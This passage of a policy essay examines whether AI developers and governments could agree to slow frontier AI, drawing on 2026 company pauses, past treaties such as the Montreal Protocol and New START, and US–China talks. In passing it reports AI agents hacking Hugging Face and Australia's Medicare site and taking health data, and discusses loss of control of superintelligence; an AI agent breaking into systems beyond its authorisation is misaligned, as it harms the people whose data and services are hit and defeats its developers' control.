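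The companies may also hope that small sacrifices now will help them get rules that bind everyone. Amodei presented Anthropic's steps as showing that it believes in the principles he wants in law, and OpenAI used its September pause to argue for shared standards. Legislators find it easier to require something that leading companies already do. Berkowitz suggests a more defensive motive, that visible restraint may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as the ban Sanders proposed.

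Sacks told Amodei and Altman to slow down without Washington, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed down a little, so the strongest form of that accusation looks wrong. But the hope of regulation could easily explain sacrifices this small, because a law that restrains every competitor would be worth a few weeks' delay.

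Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he thinks, circumstances dictate what it does in ways outsiders can't easily see. The record of 2026 fits that description, but it doesn't show what either company would do if safety required a year's delay. The longest delay lasted four months, and it held back the release of Mythos but not the research behind it.

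### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but almost everything else in this record comes from the companies themselves. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Its prospectus is the best evidence of the delay, because a company can face legal penalties for making false statements to investors.

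OpenAI's September pause is no easier to verify. The company resumed training on 1 October but did not say so in detail until 23 October, so for three weeks any rival that wanted to match the pause could not have relied on it. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions and published a record of the problem. This public record confirms that somebody did the security work, but not that OpenAI stopped all the training it said it had stopped.

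Outsiders know even less about the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI never released it, so outsiders can't test whether it was dangerous or merely disappointing.

In November, OpenAI published perplexity figures meant to help others measure its progress. Outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledged that such figures are hard to compare between companies.

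Anthropic's 14-day wait would be easier to check than a limit on the speed of progress, but an evaluator would still have to judge whether a project counts as safety work, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators could make that judgment if they had the access Amodei promised, but Mowshowitz thinks they have received less. Anthropic does not seem to have said whether anyone outside the company is checking the wait.

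## Whether governments could supply the conditions for an agreement

In 2026, developers gave up weeks of time without an agreement. Getting them to give up years would probably require governments. Critics call that unrealistic, but states have accepted burdensome limits before. Five past agreements show what persuaded them and what went wrong.

### What past agreements needed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have kept making cheap CFCs and selling them to everyone else, so the protocol restricted trade with non-members. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions did much to make countries join. In the worked game, a fine for racing could turn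 a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. States usually can't be made to pay fines, but losing trade can have the same effect.

It also helped that chemical companies expected to find substitutes within years, and that the United States expected to gain even if it acted alone. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites the American government's estimates that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if no other country had cut its CFCs, so by these figures the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

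The nearest AI equivalent of the substitutes would be a safe method with a low safety tax, which nobody has for the most powerful systems. Chip restrictions could serve as an equivalent of the trade restrictions if the United States offered its best chips only to countries that accept limits. But it denies those chips to China regardless of what China agrees to, so the chip restrictions give China no reason to accept limits. They may also matter less over time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the chips it can still buy because it is trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind.

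The 1988 Basel accord dealt directly with competitiveness. A bank that holds more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses, is safer but usually less profitable. American banks complained that stricter rules at home would help their Japanese rivals. American and British regulators agreed on a common standard in 1987 and pressed other countries to adopt it. Under the accord, international banks in the main financial countries had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that Japan accepted the standard because the United States and Britain could have shut its banks out of their markets.

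Basel shows that a country can regulate its own companies first and then get rivals to follow, which is roughly the approach Kokotajlo now recommends for China. Basel worked without a binding treaty because each country's regulators enforced the standard at home. But Japanese banks probably needed access to New York and London more than Chinese developers need American customers. Banks also learned to move money into assets that the rules treated as safer than they were, just as AI developers could compete in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

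The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them.

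A weapons ban without inspectors may restrain a state that doesn't much want the weapon, but the United States and China both want advanced AI. An AI agreement would be easier to inspect in one respect than a ban on biological weapons. A biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, but a frontier training run is harder to disguise because it needs so many chips and so much electricity.

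Inspections don't guarantee that an agreement will last, however, and Astral Codex Ten cites two agreements as warnings. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, took effect in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The limits in the nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016. President Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

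The 12 years for which New START worked would be just about enough for Plan A, but MIRI thinks a halt may have to last decades. The collapse of an AI agreement could also be worse than the collapse of New START. New START limited both arsenals, so neither side ended up with a much larger one. Under Plan A, computing power would keep growing, perhaps 10- or 100-fold within a few years. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team would guess a hundredfold increase makes AI research about ten times faster. That is well below Davidson's factor of 25 for self-improvement, but it would still fit a year's progress into about five weeks.

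### What the United States and China have agreed

The Chinese and US governments talk to each other about AI. Both signed a declaration on its capabilities and risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Their negotiators also discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

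Days later, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to start a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House described the results similarly. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and said both leaders had agreed to use that term.

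The channel is meant for emergencies. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim might think it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not under attack. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. No public text seems to have settled either of Wu's questions by early December.

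The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Governments can therefore open a channel for communication long before they agree to limits. If limits on AI also took nine years to follow, they would come far too late in the view of Kokotajlo, who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before 2030 unless somebody slows down.

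Trump soon made clear that the channel was not a partnership. At the start of October, he refused to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

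Three days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC that the leaders had instead agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. In its one sentence on AI, Xi said that the countries should coordinate against its safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

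These accounts don't contradict each other, but the more specific promise comes only from the American side. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how it would work. The promise builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to all major military action is real progress if China shares Bessent's understanding of the new promise.

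The promise is a poor test of whether either country would accept a safety tax. Generals already have good reasons not to let a machine start a war, so the countries may give up very little by keeping the promise. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that the United States must stay ahead. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the understanding seems to have no inspectors.

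Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Amodei lists possible agreements from easiest to hardest: bans on plainly dangerous uses, tests before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause. The military understanding is of the easiest kind, and the exchange on testing that Bessent hoped for would have been a small step towards the second. Only the last two kinds would make rivals share a large loss of competitiveness.

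Gilad Abiri, who argued against dropping safeguards to win the race, proposed in a Chinese opinion article that the two countries next discuss what testing developers must do before they release a system (Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). That is a sensible topic because each government could apply the agreed requirements to its own companies, as bank regulators did after Basel. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business summit in Shenzhen, thought that both sides might prefer to begin with an easier subject, farm trade, to build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

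### What Washington will accept

Trump's public position is the most obvious obstacle. At the United Nations in September, he said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reported that he also repeated his claim that fears about AI were a "hoax".

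A week later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The Basel accord also had no legal force, but national regulators turned it into binding rules for their banks. No American agency has done the same with this Accord. The Accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, so companies could comply fully and still race each other.

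By November, Trump sounded a little more open. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that after Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and spoke of "joint guardrails". But he would not accept rules that might "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and repeated that whoever wins the race wins. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warnings in Shenzhen about regulation with Xi's call for human control. His statements leave room for tests and emergency contacts, but hardly for a slowdown in which the United States would lose its lead.

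Washington may not be the only obstacle to a slowdown, since it is unclear whether China is ready for one. Beijing has not said publicly how much capability it would give up for "human control", a principle that almost anyone can support. China also stayed out of a September declaration in which more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures. Its leaders may be sincere about the danger and still want to catch up before accepting limits.

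Congress could act without the president's enthusiasm, but it has not passed a law that slows frontier development. Proposals include the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence and the industry's weaker draft. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgement and accountability in military uses of AI. Neither has passed, but they would put something close to the Shenzhen promise into American law. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

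Some states have done more. A California law in force since January 2026 makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law makes anyone wait before training or using a model. Both could still help with an agreement, because a government must know what its companies are doing before it can show a rival.

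American voters may be more willing than their leaders to accept delay. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed about 3,000 American adults in the spring of 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This is a large majority, and it predates the incidents of 2026. But the choice put no figure on the delay, and it didn't test what people would want if China kept going. Voters can also favour a rule without caring enough about it to change their vote. (Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so even a reliable poll in China would be weaker evidence of what Beijing might sign.)

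### Whether other countries could lead

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the most ambitious plan of any leader outside the two AI powers. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails:

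1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails resemble things that developers have already promised or that some laws require. The first could be far more demanding. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, warned Burnham in a letter that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026). Burnham has not said whether he means the first guardrail literally or as an aspiration. Taken literally, it would require governments to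 stop developers from building such systems until that evidence existed, whereas an aspiration would place no burden on anyone.

Burnham's timetable is another weakness. The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and he said that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December. But Britain will probably avoid any substantial move there and begin private talks instead, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis. A senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". The compact would need approval from both Washington and Beijing.

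Britain did not join the September declaration led by Norway and Finland and supported by Germany, Canada and Ireland. mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026) reports that Burnham's government feared a formal agreement would alienate the White House. The White House had also told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers confirmed that the models did not threaten American systems. If Washington restricts what its closest ally can test, it seems very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres soon.

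Countries without frontier developers can't slow frontier AI development by restraining themselves, but they could refuse to supply those who won't accept limits, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade with outsiders. ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, is Dutch, and most such chips come from Taiwan. But the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on American trade or protection, and neither the declaration nor the compact is reported to include a threat to cut off supplies.

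In July, the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Most of the requirements had been due in August 2026. The delay shows that even governments that favour regulation may hesitate when it becomes expensive for their own companies. It doesn't show that Europe would reject pacing, because the requirements concern how people use AI rather than how fast developers improve it.

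### Whether the incidents of 2026 moved governments

Supporters of an agreement expect crises to create the political will that is missing now. Several alarming incidents occurred during the year, though none on the scale these supporters have in mind, and governments responded.

Australia is the clearest case. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had hacked the website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and taken health data. Australia signed the declaration that week. In Britain, an attack in late November forced some services of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham cited evidence that AI had assisted it. He announced his four guardrails within days, although two months earlier he had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency.

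The incidents also gave Washington and Beijing an obvious reason to want an emergency channel. Trump's change of tone is harder to interpret. He was still talking about a hoax two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and he spoke of moderate regulations only after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

How governments responded matters as much as how concerned they were. After the attack on the pensions department, Britain ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. It is also passing a law requiring operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These are reasonable responses to hacking, but apart from the testing they would do little about a developer that trains a dangerous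 model too soon.

People also disagree about what an incident means. Gina Neff, who directs a technology centre at the University of Cambridge, called the Medicare breach a cybercrime against the state rather than the work of a rogue agent. If she is right, the remedy is to hold the company responsible, but the case for slowing down is much stronger if the agents were beyond their makers' control. A crisis can therefore create plenty of political will to act but none for an agreement on pace, and no government seems to have imposed a limit on pace by early December.

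### Which conditions are in place

| Condition | Past example | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals discuss the danger | US–Soviet hotline | Met: they have agreed on a channel and a dialogue |
| An affordable substitute exists | Montreal Protocol | Partly met: safeguards for today's models can be cheap, but nobody has a safe superintelligence |
| Staying out costs more than joining | Montreal Protocol | Missing: American chip controls apply to China either way |
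| Rivals follow the same rule | Basel accord | Missing: neither country limits the pace of its own developers |
| Inspectors can catch cheating | Biological Weapons Convention | Partly met: large sites are easy to find, but neither country has agreed to inspections |
| The deal survives political change | New START, Iran deal | Missing: relations depend heavily on two leaders |

These conditions don't all matter equally. The American government could supply the fourth at home by passing a law like Amodei's. It could begin to supply the third by offering China chips in return for limits, although its policy is now moving in the opposite direction. Engineers can work on inspection before anyone agrees to it.

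The last condition is the hardest to supply in advance. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January. An agreement that depends on their friendship could end as quickly as the Iran deal did when a new president took over. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to abandon, but Russia stopped participating in New START even though the Senate had ratified it.

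### How likely people think an agreement is

Most outside experts quoted on the subject are pessimistic. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He did think Trump's confidence in the American lead made smaller talks easier, because a president who feels safely ahead can risk them. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, considered a slowdown possible in theory but called the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" in the current world. Neither expert ruled out an agreement.

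Kokotajlo's team, which designed Plan A, doesn't expect governments to adopt it either. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August, the host said that after the Hugging Face incident the team had raised its odds of adoption from 15% to 18% and lowered its odds of an all-out race by the United States from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. He said he was very encouraged that more than 1,000 employees had asked for the means to slow down and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the request, which he took to mean that the companies were no longer set on racing.

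Racing lost ten points, and Plan A gained only three. The other seven went to other outcomes, including a slowdown of a few months within the American lead, an attempt to hold China back by force or sabotage, and a complete shutdown. So even in a supporter's view, the summer's events mainly made doing nothing less likely and made Plan A only slightly more likely. The figures predate Trump's speech to the United Nations and both of his autumn meetings with Xi.

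Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that Plan A reinforces a harmful story about a race with China by accepting that there is a race to win, when neither side can win if both would lose control of superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought Ngo might be right and has wondered whether his own team made the politics harder, but he said the team had wanted to start from what policymakers already believe. Trump has insisted that whoever wins the race wins, which suggests that an agreement depends heavily on whether leaders believe the race can be won. In the worked game, a government that expects no disaster (D = 0) always does better by racing unless somebody can catch it doing so.

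The invented numbers in the earlier comparison of two methods give a rough idea of what an 18% chance of an agreement would justify. Relying entirely on the method that needs an agreement would require a 29% chance, so 18% is too low for that. But it is just enough to make trying for an agreement worthwhile, even if the effort halved the fallback method's chance of success from 20% to 10%. Once adopted, the agreement must also last. If it had a 60% chance of lasting long enough, the overall chance would fall to about 11%, and the attempt would be worthwhile only if the fallback kept at least a 14% chance of success.
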